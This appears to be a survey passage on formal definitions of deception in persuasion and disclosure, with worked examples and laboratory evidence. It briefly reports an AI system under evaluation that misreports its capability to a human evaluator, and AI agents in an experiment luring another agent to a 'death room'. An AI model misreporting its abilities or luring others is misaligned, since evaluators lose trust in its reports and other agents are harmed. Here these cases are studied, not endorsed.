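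The two wrong forecasts still average out to the correct 1/2. Spiegler proves in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?* that forecasts based on one observed variable are right on average, whatever the true probabilities, exactly when the graph is "perfect", meaning that any two variables shown as causes of a third are themselves linked. Both the government's graph and the pill buyer's are perfect.

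In a perfect graph, observation alone can't determine the direction of any single arrow. The belief that good health makes people take pills would fit the seller's figures as well as the belief that pills make people healthy. Being right on average is therefore weak evidence that a receiver understands the effects of its actions.

A sender can raise the receiver's average belief if the graph is not perfect. In Spiegler's example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm that makes it may secretly sponsor a review. A good product adds one point to the review's score, and sponsorship adds another. Consumers know that quality and sponsorship both affect the score, but they assume that good and bad products are sponsored equally often, much as a cursed receiver would. If sponsorship costs almost nothing, the firm's best policy is to sponsor half of its bad products and none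 of its good ones. A product with a score of 1 is then good with probability 2/3, but consumers think the probability is 3/4. Their average belief that a product is good rises from 1/2 to 9/16, and no other sponsorship policy can raise it more.

Sponsoring a bad product is deceptive by Sobel's test even if consumers are ideal, because a score of 0 would have revealed that the product was bad. If consumers use the wrong graph, the firm can also raise its average reputation, which would be impossible with ideal consumers. This gain depends on how the variables are distributed. Spiegler shows that if they follow a joint normal distribution, forecasts are right on average under any graph, so the firm's average reputation doesn't rise.

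### Senders who supply the interpretation

If a receiver has no model of its own for interpreting the data, the sender can offer one. *Strategic Interpretations* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen, 2019) studies a sender whose messages have several parts and who explains only some of them. The explanations consist of true statistics, and the receiver ignores any unexplained part.

A car dealer, for example, might put two stamps on each car's papers, each green or red. Sound cars get two green stamps, and faulty cars get one green and one red, in random order. The buyer doesn't know what the stamps mean, so the dealer provides records for one of the car's green stamps. The records truthfully show that the stamp in that position is green on every sound car and on half of the faulty ones. If 40% of cars are sound, the buyer concludes that this one is sound with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or 57%,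 and buys it. An ideal receiver would know that a red stamp appears only on faulty cars.

By Sobel's test the dealer deceives the buyer of a faulty car, because explaining both stamps would have revealed the fault. The dealer can sell every car this way as long as at least a third are sound. More stamps make it easier. With K stamps, the dealer turns half of them green on a faulty car (rounding down if K is odd) and explains only those. If S is the number of ways to choose that many stamps, the highest possible share of sales is

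min{1, π(1 + S)},

where π is the share of sound cars. With four stamps, S is 6, so every car sells if one in seven is sound. With ten stamps, one in 253 is enough.

This power is more limited if the dealer can produce records for only one stamp at a time, in which case the threshold with ten stamps is about one in eleven. Ideal buyers also limit the dealer's power. Suppose there are two stamps, 40% of the cars are sound, and the dealer can't tell the buyers apart. The dealer sells to all of them if none is ideal, and makes 90% of possible sales if a quarter are. Once half are ideal, the dealer does best to treat everyone as ideal and makes 80% of possible sales, assuming the dealer can commit to a stamping policy in advance.

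*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) lets the sender offer false interpretations of data that the receiver also sees. The sender proposes a model, which specifies how likely the data would be in each state. The receiver adopts this model if it makes the data at least as likely as the receiver's default model does, and then applies Bayes' rule. The receiver doesn't consider why the sender prefers that model.

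Their main example is an entrepreneur whose first two start-ups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor who assumes that all five had the same chance of success, and who initially considers every value of that chance equally likely, expects the sixth to succeed with probability 57%. The entrepreneur suggests that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three start-ups are relevant to the sixth. Under this model, the forecast rises to 80%. The model also fits the record better, giving this exact sequence of results a probability of 8.3%, compared with 1.7% under the investor's model. The investor therefore adopts the entrepreneur's model, even if the original one was true.

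The requirement to fit the data also restricts what a sender can make believable. Under any model m, the posterior for state ω is P(data | ω, m) × P(ω) / P(data | m). The first factor is at most 1, and m has to fit at least as well as the default model d, so

posterior of ω ≤ P(ω) / P(data | d).

Suppose 20% of investment funds are good, and an investor thinks that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high returns. High returns then have a probability of 35%, and seeing them raises the investor's belief that a fund is good to 43%. A broker who tells a different story about high returns can raise that belief to at most 0.20 / 0.35, or 57%. If only 10% of funds were good, the limit would be 33%, and no story about high returns could persuade someone who invests only at 50% or more. The investor would reject a claim that high returns prove a fund is good, because it implies that high returns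 are rarer than the investor thinks. The sender can change beliefs more when the default model explains the data badly. In the start-up example, a sender could convince an investor who is open to any model that the probability of success is 99%.

If the investor's original model is true and the fund is bad, the broker's pitch is deceptive by Sobel's test, because silence would have left the investor with a more accurate belief. If the fund is good, the same false pitch moves the investor closer to the truth and is not deceptive. But in both cases the investor now has a wrong idea of what high returns indicate, and will misread the next fund's record too. A test confined to the immediate state misses this error, as with the pill.

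Competition between senders doesn't reliably help receivers. If receivers will consider any model, then with two or more senders there is always an equilibrium in which the data leaves beliefs at the prior, because a model that makes the observed data inevitable fits the data better than any other. Adding senders can also eliminate an equilibrium in which receivers believe the truth.

Checking how well a story fits the data protects a receiver even less when the story is a false causal one. If a seller's figures show that people who take a pill are healthier, "the pill keeps people well" and "careful people take the pill" explain them equally well. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that the receiver settles such ties in the sender's favour.

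### Games in which players hold different graphs

A structural causal game has one graph, which all the players know, so it can't directly represent a seller who understands the pill and a buyer who doesn't. Gal and Pfeffer's *Networks of Influence Diagrams* deals with this by giving each agent its own multi-agent influence diagram. These diagrams resemble structural causal games, though their arrows need not be causal, and they can also represent agents' conflicting beliefs about each other.

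Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, point out that these networks assume a common prior, so all differences in belief come from different information. They drop that assumption. In their framework, one diagram describes the real game, and each player has beliefs about which diagram is correct and about what the other players believe.

One example is an AI system under evaluation. Its capability is high with probability 0.1, and it reports either "high" or "low". The human evaluator already knows the capability and wants to deploy the system only if the report is honest. The system's causal diagram lacks the arrow from capability to the human's decision, so the system wrongly assumes that the human sees only the report. It also wrongly assumes that the human is looking for low capability. It therefore always reports "low", and the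 human refuses to deploy it whenever its capability is high. No common prior could produce these beliefs, because the human is certain of the real game and the system assigns that game probability zero.

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that such games have Nash equilibria under standard conditions, but find the concept too permissive because it allows a player to be certain of one diagram and still expect others to act irrationally within it. For players who reason to a limited depth, Foxabbott and colleagues instead fix behaviour at the lowest level and work out the best responses at each level above it, as in level-k reasoning.

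Nobody appears to have restated a definition of deception in either framework, even though Ward also worked on the definition for structural causal games. How to do so seems fairly clear in outline. Whether a proposition is false would depend on the real diagram. Whether the receiver believes it would depend on the receiver's diagram, and the sender's beliefs and intentions would depend on the sender's diagram. In the pill example, the real diagram has no arrow from pill to health, the buyer's diagram has one, and the seller knows both facts. If the seller chose the report to bring about the purchase, the seller deceived the buyer.

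Some details would need work. The existing test of belief needs a proposition that the receiver could observe, and nobody can observe an arrow. One could instead ask what the buyer would do if they were certain that a diagram without the arrow was correct. The buyer's diagram also has no variable for carefulness, so the buyer has no belief about whether careful people take the pill, and by this definition nobody could deceive them about it. Finally, Foxabbott and colleagues take each player's beliefs about the diagrams as given. Judging a report of statistics would also require a rule like Spiegler's for how the report changes the probabilities in the receiver's diagram.

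## One true report judged by several definitions and receivers

Whether a message counts as deceptive can depend on both the definition and the receiver. A single hypothetical example makes it possible to vary one while holding the other fixed. A product is good or bad with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. The seller of a bad product can admit this in one line or issue a report of 50 true items, one of which states the defect. A good product's report also has 50 true items, but none states a defect. The buyer reads five items at random and buys if the product seems more likely to be good than bad. The example's figures come from applying the published definitions to it, not from any paper.

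As in Grossman's market, sellers may withhold information but can't lie. Any buyer who reads a one-line admission is therefore certain that the product is bad. The question is whether a seller who writes the long report instead has deceived the buyer.

### Five buyers

Take first a buyer who draws no conclusion from the length of the report. If the product is bad, the five items include the defect with probability 5/50, or 0.1, and the buyer is then certain. Otherwise the buyer sees five clean items. This happens 90% of the time with a bad product and always with a good one, so Bayes' rule gives

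μ(bad | five clean items) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.9 / 1.9 = 0.474.

The buyer now thinks the product is slightly more likely to be good, and buys it. The buyer's belief in the truth, averaged over the items they might read, is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.474 = 0.526.

This buyer is calibrated if every seller writes a long report, because the length then carries no information. Sellers of bad products have good reason to write one, because a long report leads to a sale nine times in ten and an admission never does.

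Four other buyers make useful comparisons:

- An ideal reader reads all 50 items, finds the defect and refuses.
- A buyer who ignores every message stays at 0.5 and also refuses, because good is not likelier than bad.
- A buyer who takes a clean sample as proof reads five items and, unless one of them states the defect, becomes certain that the product is good. The average belief in "bad" is then only 0.1.
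- A buyer who infers from the length reads five items but decides that the product is bad because the report is long. This is correct if good sellers can prove quality in one line, say with a certificate, so that only bad sellers write long reports.

### The verdicts

The table shows whether the long report counts as deceptive when the product is bad. A percentage is the share of cases in which it does.

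| Buyer | Average belief in "bad" | Compared with other messages | Compared with the prior, on average | Compared with the prior, case by case | Causal-game definition | Functional definition | Average belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reader | 1 | No | No | No | No | No | −0.5 |
| Ignores every message | 0.5 | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Reads five, calibrated | 0.526 | Yes | No | 90% | 90% | 90% | −0.026 |
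| Reads five, takes a clean sample as proof | 0.1 | Yes | Yes | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.4 |
| Reads five, infers from the length | 1 | No | No | No | No | No | −0.5 |

Sobel's test, applied here to the average belief, compares the report with other messages that could have been sent. The report leaves the calibrated buyer with an average belief in the defect of 0.526, whereas an admission would have produced a belief of 1, so the report is deceptive. This verdict applies to the message regardless of what an individual buyer reads, so it holds even for the one calibrated buyer in ten who finds the defect. Under the causal-game and functional definitions, nobody is deceived in that case.

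Under the causal-game definition, a buyer who misses the defect believes the product is good, because they buy it but would have refused a product they knew to be bad. The seller doesn't share this belief. Suppose that writing 50 items takes a little effort. If the sale were guaranteed, the seller would rather write one line, so the seller intended the long report to bring about the sale. The algorithm that Sahbane and colleagues use would reject the long report however rarely buyers missed the defect, because one deceptive setting is enough for rejection.

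The functional definition gives the same result, but for different reasons. The seller gains from the sale, buying is rational for someone who puts the chance of a bad product at 0.474, and the seller knows that the product is bad. But these three conditions don't require the report to have had any effect. Suppose 51% of products are good. A buyer who ignores every message then buys, the seller gains, and the buyer's belief differs from the seller's, so all three conditions hold even though the report had no effect. *AI Deception* does consider in its commentary whether the signal changes what the receiver does, but the definition would need this as a fourth condition to exclude the case.

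In the last column, "the product is bad" is the only fact that matters, the report is a single utterance, and each of the five buyers in turn replaces the listener used by Abdulhai and colleagues. That listener would find the defect, and with ε at 0.05 the score would be −0.45.

If a good product is worth 1 to the buyer and a bad one costs 1, the calibrated buyer and the one who takes a clean sample as proof buy the same products. Definitions based on what the buyer does can't separate them, although the calibrated buyer thinks the purchase is close to a coin toss and the other is certain the product is good. Both gain 0.05 per product on average, so the overconfidence is harmless. If a bad product costs 2, the calibrated buyer refuses after a clean sample and breaks even, while the overconfident one still buys and loses 0.4 per product on average.

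It is also possible to do without a benchmark. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, model a sender who pays one penalty for departing from the literal truth and another for deception, which they set at

(e/2) × (receiver's expectation − sender's expectation)²,

where e is the severity of the penalty. They find that a heavier penalty for lying reduces exaggeration but makes reports less informative, and that a heavier penalty for deception does the reverse. The long report would incur no lying penalty, because every item in it is true. If a good product counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, the squared gap averages 0.249 for the calibrated buyer. It is 0.25 for the buyer who ignores every message, so the seller would pay slightly more for "deceiving" someone whom no message could reach. This difficulty doesn't arise in Bertomeu and Cheynel's own model, where the receiver is exactly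 Bayesian and always responds to the report.

*Four Bridges* (2026) gives some idea of how often the gap between written and received text changes a verdict in practice. In this experiment, AI agents exchange messages in a game in which one of them knows more than the others. A length limit cut off the end of 975 of the 9,753 messages in the baseline condition. Judging the informed agent by the text that the others received, instead of the text it wrote, changed the verdict in 13 of 392 runs. In ten of these, the agent had assigned another agent to a "death room" in the part that nobody received, so the verdict changed from an attempt to lure to withholding. Losing this text makes the agent's conduct look better, whereas a similar loss in the product report makes the seller's conduct look worse because the unread text contains the honest disclosure.

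### Why calibrated receivers improve on average

The calibrated buyer's average of 0.526 is above the prior, and no choice of numbers could have put it below. To see why, let r be whatever the receiver takes in, q(r | θ) its probability in state θ, and q(r) its overall probability. After r, a calibrated receiver's belief in θ is P(θ) q(r | θ) / q(r). When θ is the true state, the average belief in it is therefore

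Σ q(r | θ) × P(θ) q(r | θ) / q(r) = P(θ) × Σ q(r | θ)² / q(r),

where the sums run over everything the receiver might take in. The average is at least P(θ) if the sum on the right is at least 1. Consider

Σ (q(r | θ) − q(r))² / q(r),

which can't be negative, because it adds up squares divided by positive numbers. Multiplying it out gives Σ q(r | θ)² / q(r) − 2 + 1, since each set of probabilities adds up to 1. The sum is therefore at least 1. It equals 1 only if everything the receiver might take in is exactly as likely in state θ as it is overall, which means that it says nothing about whether θ is true.

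For the long report, the sum is 0.1²/0.05 + 0.9²/0.95 = 1.053, and half of that is 0.526.

Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove the result with logarithms and illustrate it with a die. Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that the die is loaded so that it shows a five one time in five. If it is loaded, 80% of throws show another number and lower her probability to 9.6%, but a five raises it to 11.8%, so the average is 10.06%. Similarly, the sample moves the buyer's belief away from the truth nine times in ten, but the tenth time it moves it toward the truth by more than enough to offset the other nine.

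Their proof also shows that the average logarithm of the belief in the true state can't fall either, a stronger result that the statistician I. J. Good credited to Alan Turing. Finding the defect gives the buyer 1 bit of information in favour of the truth and missing it gives −0.078 bits, for an average of 0.03 bits.

A calibrated receiver can't often be badly wrong either. Hart and Rinott (2020) show in *Posterior Probabilities* that if a state has prior probability p, a calibrated belief of x in that state is x/p times as common when the state is true as it is overall. If half of products are bad, a calibrated buyer facing a bad product can give "bad" a probability below 1% in at most 2% of cases. The buyer who takes a clean sample as proof gives "bad" a probability of zero in 90% of cases.

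A definition that compares the average belief in the true state with the prior therefore cannot count a sender's behaviour as deceptive towards a calibrated receiver. The same is true of a definition based on average belief misalignment when there is one yes-or-no fact. This limit does not apply to Sobel's definition, which compares the message with other messages, or to the causal-game and functional definitions, which depend on what the buyer does in each case.

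The result holds on average across all bad sellers' messages, but not necessarily for each message. Suppose half of the bad sellers admit the defect and the other half write long reports. A long report is then evidence that the product is good, and after five clean items a calibrated buyer puts the chance of a bad product at 0.31. The average belief in "bad" after a bad seller's long report is 0.38, which is below the prior, but the admissions raise the average over all bad products to 0.69. The long report becomes deceptive relative to the prior once more than one bad seller in nine admits the defect, so under this benchmark one seller's honesty can make another seller's report count as deceptive.

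The average also doesn't settle how to classify the nine buyers in ten who miss the defect. Skyrms's definition requires misinformation to be systematic, which *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) explains as a pattern of misinformation rather than a single instance. Nine misled buyers in ten look like a pattern, but the average belief of all ten moves towards the truth. The verdict depends on whether the signal is the whole report or the five items that a particular buyer read.

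### A defect in a particular place

Hart and Rinott warn about propositions that cover several states. In their example, three states are equally likely, and a Bayesian wants to know whether the true state is one of the last two. If the third state is the true one, the average belief that the true state is one of the last two falls from 0.667 to 0.657, even though that belief is correct.

"The product is bad" is a proposition of this kind, because the defect could be in any of the 50 items. Suppose that across the market the defect is equally likely to be in each item, and that buyers always read only the first five. If one seller's defect is in item 17, buyers of that product never find it, so their belief in "bad" always falls to 0.474, even though they are calibrated. Their belief in the exact truth, that the defect is in item 17, rises from 0.01 to 0.0105, as the proof requires.

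A seller can therefore mislead calibrated buyers on average by differing from other sellers, much like an untypical sender in McWhirter's account. If all bad sellers put the defect after the fifth item, a calibrated buyer would learn nothing from a clean opening and stay at 0.5.

Belief misalignment has the same problem. For a buyer who has read five clean items, the score is 0.026 if the only listed fact is that the product is bad, so the report counts as misleading. If the list instead has 50 facts, one about whether each item is defective, the total distance between the buyer's beliefs and the truth falls from 1.480 to 1.453. The score is then −0.027, and the report counts as informative, even though the buyer's beliefs are the same in both calculations.

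### Reading more of the report

When calibrated buyers read more of the report, they are less misled on average, but those who still miss the defect are more misled. If a buyer reads a fraction f of the items, the belief in "bad" is (1 − f)/(2 − f) after missing the defect and 1/(2 − f) on average.

| Items read | Chance of finding the defect | Belief in "bad" after missing it | Average belief in "bad" | Share of bad products sold |
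|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 1 | 2% | 0.495 | 0.505 | 98% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.474 | 0.526 | 90% |
| 25 | 50% | 0.333 | 0.667 | 50% |
| 45 | 90% | 0.091 | 0.909 | 10% |
| 49 | 98% | 0.020 | 0.980 | 2% |
| 50 | 100% | – | 1 | 0% |

Hart and Rinott note in their companion paper, also called *Posterior Probabilities* (2022), that each additional observation raises the average belief in the truth, although a single observation may lower belief in the truth. The buyer's average gain also rises steadily, from 0 to 0.5, if a good product is worth 1 and a bad one costs 1.

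But a buyer who reads more and still misses the defect ends up further from the truth, because a longer run of clean items is stronger evidence of a good product. After 25 clean items, the buyer puts the chance of a bad product at 0.333. One measure of the combined effect is the chance of a miss multiplied by how far a miss lowers the buyer's belief that the product is bad. This measure is 0.024 for a buyer who reads five items, peaks at 0.086 for 29 items, and then declines.

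The verdicts also don't change steadily as the buyer reads more. If the buyer reads nothing, not even an admission, the report is not deceptive under any of the definitions. Under the causal-game and functional definitions, a buyer who reads one item is deceived 98% of the time, and that share falls to zero as the buyer reads the rest. Under Sobel's test, the report is deceptive whenever the buyer reads from one to 49 items. A buyer who reads one item instead of none therefore goes from being impossible to deceive to being deceived nearly always, yet is slightly better off.

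In this example, reading more never harms the buyer, because the seller writes the same report regardless. It can do harm if senders adjust what they write. *When competence hurts* (2017) studies messages that may be noisy because the subject is complex, the sender has made little effort or the receiver is not very competent. Noise is therefore not necessarily bad news, and the equilibria that are best for senders contain as much noise as possible. A more competent receiver may get less information and a lower payoff than a somewhat less competent one.

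### What the buyer makes of the length

The buyer who infers from the length also reads only five items, but ends up as well informed as the ideal reader. If good sellers can prove quality in one line, the average belief in "bad" after a bad seller's long report is:

| | Infers from the length | Draws nothing from the length |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all 50 items | 1 | 1 |
| Reads five items | 1 | 0.526 |

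Only a buyer with both limits is misled, because either reading everything or thinking about the seller's motives is enough to avoid being misled. A buyer who thinks about motives applies unravelling to the form of the message, by asking why a seller with a good product would have written 50 items.

In this market, a buyer who infers nothing from the report's length is not calibrated. After five clean items, this buyer puts the chance of a bad product at 0.474, although every product with a long report is bad. The average belief is still 0.526, so the report is not deceptive relative to the prior. That benchmark gives the same result for a buyer who made the best possible use of five items and one who overlooked an obvious clue.

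The clue works even if few good sellers have a short proof. Suppose a share g of good sellers lack one and have to write long reports. After five clean items, a buyer who takes this into account puts the chance of a bad product at 0.9/(0.9 + g) and buys only if g is above 0.9. If more than one in ten good sellers has a short proof, g is below 0.9 and this buyer refuses every product with a long report.

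If one in five has a certificate, a buyer who sees a clean sample believes "bad" with probability 0.529. The bad seller's long report is still deceptive by Sobel's test, because an admission would have raised that probability to 1. It is no longer deceptive by the causal-game or functional definition, because there is no sale. It is also no longer deceptive relative to the prior, because even a buyer who misses the defect has moved towards the truth.

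If good sellers have no short proof, every seller writes a long report, so thinking about motives doesn't help. A buyer who reasons perfectly about the sellers but reads only five items is still at 0.474 after a clean sample. Limited reading alone then makes the report deceptive by Sobel's test and by the causal-game and functional definitions. Perez-Richet and Prady concentrate on markets like this. They point out that if good and bad sellers wrote different reports, the certifier would recognize each and never make a mistake, which they consider unrealistic. They also allow for good products that need a somewhat complex description, so a long report need not contain padding.

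The harm that limited reading does by itself therefore depends on how easily good sellers can set themselves apart. In the *Complex Disclosure* laboratory experiment, senders had to report truthfully but could choose how complex to make their reports, and they chose complex ones more than half the time. This benefited senders because receivers made systematic mistakes in assessing complex reports. According to the analysis, receivers may have been naive about why senders use complexity or overconfident about their own ability to process it.

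## Experiments on how real receivers handle disclosure

In laboratory experiments, most people are neither ideal receivers nor completely credulous. Their mistakes depend on how the sender hides the information. They tend to think too well of a sender who stays silent, and they seem to trust their own reading too much when the sender gives them a long true report.

### Whether people treat silence as bad news

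Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling argument directly. In their experiment, a sender sees a secret number and either shows it to the receiver or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess and the sender earns more for a high one, so an ideal receiver would take silence to mean the lowest possible number.

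Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. Jin and colleagues also asked both sides what they expected. Senders' beliefs about receivers were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld. Receivers' guesses were also closely related to their beliefs about senders, so they mostly acted sensibly on a mistaken view. Their mistake was in the third of the receiver's tasks, inferring why the sender said nothing.

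The result rules out the ideal receiver as a model of newcomers to the game. Choosing among the alternatives is harder, because the average guess could be the same whether every receiver is half-cursed or half of them ignore silence. According to *Complex Disclosure*, immediate and repeated feedback was crucial in bringing play close to full unravelling. None of the alternatives explains this in its simplest form, because a receiver with a fixed degree of cursedness or a fixed number of reasoning steps would never learn. A sender who hides the lowest number deceives a newcomer by Sobel's test, but not someone who has learned to take silence as proof of that number.

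In the experiment reported in *Communication with Evidence in the Lab* (2018), senders could disclose part of what they knew. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet represent the senders' incentives as a graph, which can be drawn with an arrow from each type of sender to any type it would like the receiver to mistake it for. In Grossman's apple market, all the arrows point towards fuller boxes, so a suspicious buyer can always assume the worst. If the arrows form a loop, there may be no single worst case to assume. Receivers took the disclosed evidence into account and did better in games without loops, while senders did better in games with them. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet found the data largely consistent with a model of strategic thinking that doesn't assume equilibrium.

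Senders can also be vague without being silent. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) reports two studies of this. In one, members of the public told receivers how likely some abstract events were. In the other, academics described research findings to policymakers. Paying senders to persuade made them 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to use words instead of numbers. They slanted their words more than their numbers, and receivers were persuaded. An ideal receiver who knew about the payments would have allowed for both the slant and the choice of words.

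How a receiver should interpret silence depends on whether the sender can lie. Frechette (2017) describes a game, from joint work with Lizzeri and Perego, that varies this. The state is low or high, the receiver tries to match it, and the sender wins whenever the receiver chooses "high". The sender may say "low", "high" or nothing. One version of the game allows any of these messages, and the other forbids lying. If lying is impossible, an ideal receiver takes silence to mean "low". If lying is possible and the receiver would choose "low" without any information, no message should make the receiver choose "high". A fully cursed receiver would keep the prior after silence in both versions, so comparing them isolates how well people reason about the sender's motives.

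*Rules and Commitment in Communication* concerns a further variation, whether the sender has to commit to a strategy in advance. In theory, commitment has opposite effects depending on whether the sender can lie. If Yang and Zhang's apple seller can lie, commitment makes some honest communication credible, so the buyer learns more. If the seller can't lie, the buyer would learn everything without commitment. With commitment, the buyer learns less, because the seller can stay silent about the apples that the original scheme labels "probably good" and the buyer still buys them.

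### True reports that take work to read

In *Complex Disclosure* (2022), Jin, Luca and Martin removed the option of silence. The sender must truthfully report a secret number between 1 and 10, but chooses how many numbers the report contains, up to 20. A computer then produces a table of that many whole numbers, each between −10 and 10, that add up to the secret number. A sender with a 7 can therefore show a single "7" or 20 positive and negative numbers that sum to 7. The receiver has 60 seconds to guess the secret number.

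The main sessions took place in a Harvard Business School laboratory with 294 participants, all aged 25 or younger. Each played 30 rounds with changing partners, sometimes as sender and sometimes as receiver. After every round they learned the secret number, the length of the report and the guess. Under the unravelling argument, every sender with a number above 1 will send a simple report if long reports create enough uncertainty.

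Senders whose secret number was 1 or 2 used at least 15 numbers in their reports more than 72% of the time, and senders whose secret number was 9 or 10 used five or fewer more than 72% of the time. A long report therefore suggested a low secret number, but not necessarily the lowest. When reports had 16 to 20 numbers, the secret number averaged 3.6, but receivers guessed 4.2 on average. By the researchers' measure, senders with a 2 earned 71% more than they would have under full unravelling, and receivers earned 30 to 33% less.

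Some guesses were too high even when the report was easy to read. When the secret number was 1 and the report had at most five numbers, receivers were off by 0.6 on average. Jin and co-authors suggest that some receivers gave up a little money to reward a sender for being straightforward, although others may have been confused about the game.

### Arithmetic, trust and overconfidence

People may guess too high after a long report because they make mistakes in adding, because they don't realize that length is a sign of bad news, or because they are too confident in their own arithmetic. The researchers measured each possible cause separately.

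Arithmetic errors alone can look like a bias. If the secret number is 1, a wrong answer can only be too high, so even a calibrated receiver will overestimate low numbers on average. But a calibrated receiver's guesses should be roughly right when averaged over all long reports, and these guesses were 0.57 too high on average. The researchers estimate that about 7% of guesses were random. Random guesses average 5.5, so they would explain only about 0.14 of the 0.57.

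Excessive trust explains surprisingly little. After the game, participants estimated the average secret number behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers. Their answers averaged 2.5, when the true figure was 3.6. They were, if anything, too suspicious, yet they had guessed 4.2 during the game. Only 12.6% of them gave an estimate that was too high. (These questions came at the end and earned no money, so the answers may not match what people believed while playing.)

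To measure arithmetic and overconfidence, the researchers gave 160 participants a paid test with four tables of 20 numbers and no sender to think about. A third of participants got all four right, but 42% thought they had, and 34% overestimated their score.

Overconfidence can matter a great deal when high numbers are rare. People added up correctly about 72.5% of the time, so if errors were spread evenly, each of the nine wrong answers would come up about 3% of the time. Suppose that 4% of long reports conceal a 7, and a receiver gets 7 as the total. The probability that 7 is right is

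(0.04 × 0.725) / (0.04 × 0.725 + 0.96 × 0.03) = 0.50.

If the receiver thinks each wrong answer comes up only 0.3% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.93. This receiver knows how rare a 7 is but hardly allows for it.

The researchers then simulated receivers with different combinations of these faults. All the receivers made arithmetic errors and some random guesses. The table shows how far their guesses after long reports were above the secret number, with negative values for guesses below it.

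| | Low numbers | Middle numbers | High numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual participants | 0.77 | 0.10 | −0.89 |
| Allow correctly for their errors and for the sender's motives | 0.71 | −0.18 | −1.66 |
| Same, but 12.6% see no significance in length | 0.73 | −0.15 | −1.55 |
| Overconfident, but none is too trusting | 0.75 | 0.02 | −0.90 |
| Overconfident, and 12.6% are too trusting | 0.76 | 0.03 | −0.89 |

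Adding overconfidence to the simulation brought it close to the actual guesses, and adding excessive trust as well hardly changed it. Risk aversion and concern for the sender's payoff also made little difference. Participants who were more overconfident overestimated by more, but so did those who were more trusting.

This evidence doesn't settle what people were thinking. In another version of the simulation, the researchers replaced overconfidence with the weight β from the formula for a distorted posterior. Bayes' rule corresponds to β = 1, but the best-fitting value was at least 16.8. A receiver with a β that large practically writes down the total. Someone might do that because they are sure of the total, or because combining it with what they know about senders is too much trouble.

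A smaller test fits either explanation. The researchers told 70 participants exactly how often each answer would occur, using the frequencies from long reports in the game. When the answer was 1, they still overestimated it by 0.95 on average, compared with 1.33 in the game. The difference could be due to chance because the test had so few participants.

Neither kind of receiver is calibrated, because a calibrated receiver allows for its own misreadings. Their mistake differs from cursed or level-k reasoning because it concerns their own ability, not the sender's strategy. It resembles the overconfidence of the borrower who multiplies a monthly rate by 12 and is 95% sure of the comparison.

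A long report of a low number is deceptive by Sobel's test, because a plain number would have left the receiver with little doubt. It is probably not deceptive relative to the prior, because each number has a prior probability of 1/10, and a receiver who usually adds up the report correctly will on average assign the true number a much higher probability.

### Complexity that isn't always deliberate

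In that experiment, a report was long only if the sender chose to make it long. In de Clippel and Rozen's *Communication, Perception, and Strategic Obfuscation* (2020), complexity is partly accidental. According to *Complex Disclosure*, the state is whichever colour is more common in a display of red and blue balls. The sender can obfuscate by making the receiver count the balls, but the sender's choice takes effect only with some probability.

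This changes what an ideal receiver should conclude. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all senders have good news and want a clear report, the other half have bad news and want an obscure one, and one sender in five in each group accidentally produces the opposite of what they wanted. An obscure report then means bad news with probability 0.8. A receiver who doesn't count and assumes that an obscure report means bad news will be right 80% of the time, so counting is worthwhile only if the extra accuracy justifies the effort. The accidents provide an honest explanation for an obscure report, so they play the same part as the good sellers without a certificate in the 50-item example.

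In de Clippel and Rozen's theory, this uncertainty can prevent unravelling entirely, even if receivers are rationally inattentive and hold correct beliefs about senders. Most senders in the experiment obfuscated strategically. Obfuscation alone is therefore not evidence that receivers are naive or overconfident. Testing for that requires examining receivers' beliefs and accuracy, as the addition experiment did.

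Other experiments give rational inattention some support. *Complex Disclosure* cites a 2015 study by Martin in which sellers set prices and buyers had to work out a product's quality from a string of sums. Behaviour largely fit a model of rationally inattentive buyers. But in a similar experiment by Kalaycı and Potters (2011), sellers also chose how long the strings were. Buyers made more mistakes with longer strings, and prices were higher. Those buyers were under strong time pressure and knew nothing about the sellers' incentives, so it is hard to tell what they thought a long string meant.

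### Avoiding or misjudging extra information

All of these games have a sender with a motive, so they can't easily show how people handle information when there is nobody to distrust. *Too Much Information*, a chapter of Guan's *Experimental Studies on Information Economics* (2024) written with Oprea and Yuksel, removes the sender. A computer draws one ball from six blue and four red ones, and participants earn $10 for guessing its colour correctly. Before guessing, they may learn which group of balls it came from. They rank 16 ways of grouping the balls and say what they would pay for each.

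One of the groupings puts six blue balls and two red ones in the first group and the other two red balls in the second. Guessing blue for the first group and red for the second is right 80% of the time, compared with 60% without any information. The grouping is therefore worth $2 to someone who cares only about expected earnings.

Moving three of the blue balls into a third group of their own leaves the best guesses right 80% of the time, so the value is still $2. But the new grouping removes more of the participant's uncertainty, 0.49 bits on average instead of 0.32. An ideal receiver would be indifferent between the two groupings.

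Participants made the best possible guess 98% of the time once they knew the group. They generally preferred more valuable groupings, but when two groupings were equally valuable, about two-thirds of participants preferred the less informative one and about a quarter seemed to prefer the more informative one. The aversion to more informative groupings sometimes led people to choose a less valuable grouping. The most likely cause is the effort of working out what a grouping is worth, because more informative groupings took longer to evaluate and the aversion remained in a version of the task with no uncertainty.

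This supports the assumption in rational inattention that people dislike information in proportion to how much uncertainty it removes, though not for the usual reason. Here the dislike arises when people choose a source, before they have read anything. A sender could therefore lose readers by adding true but useless detail, even if every reader would understand it perfectly.

In another of Guan's experiments, 100 participants had to combine information from two sources. They made the best guess 85% of the time, compared with 98% when Guan had already combined the same information into one source. When choosing between pairs of sources, they picked the more useful pair 56% of the time, compared with 77% when Guan had combined each pair into a single source.

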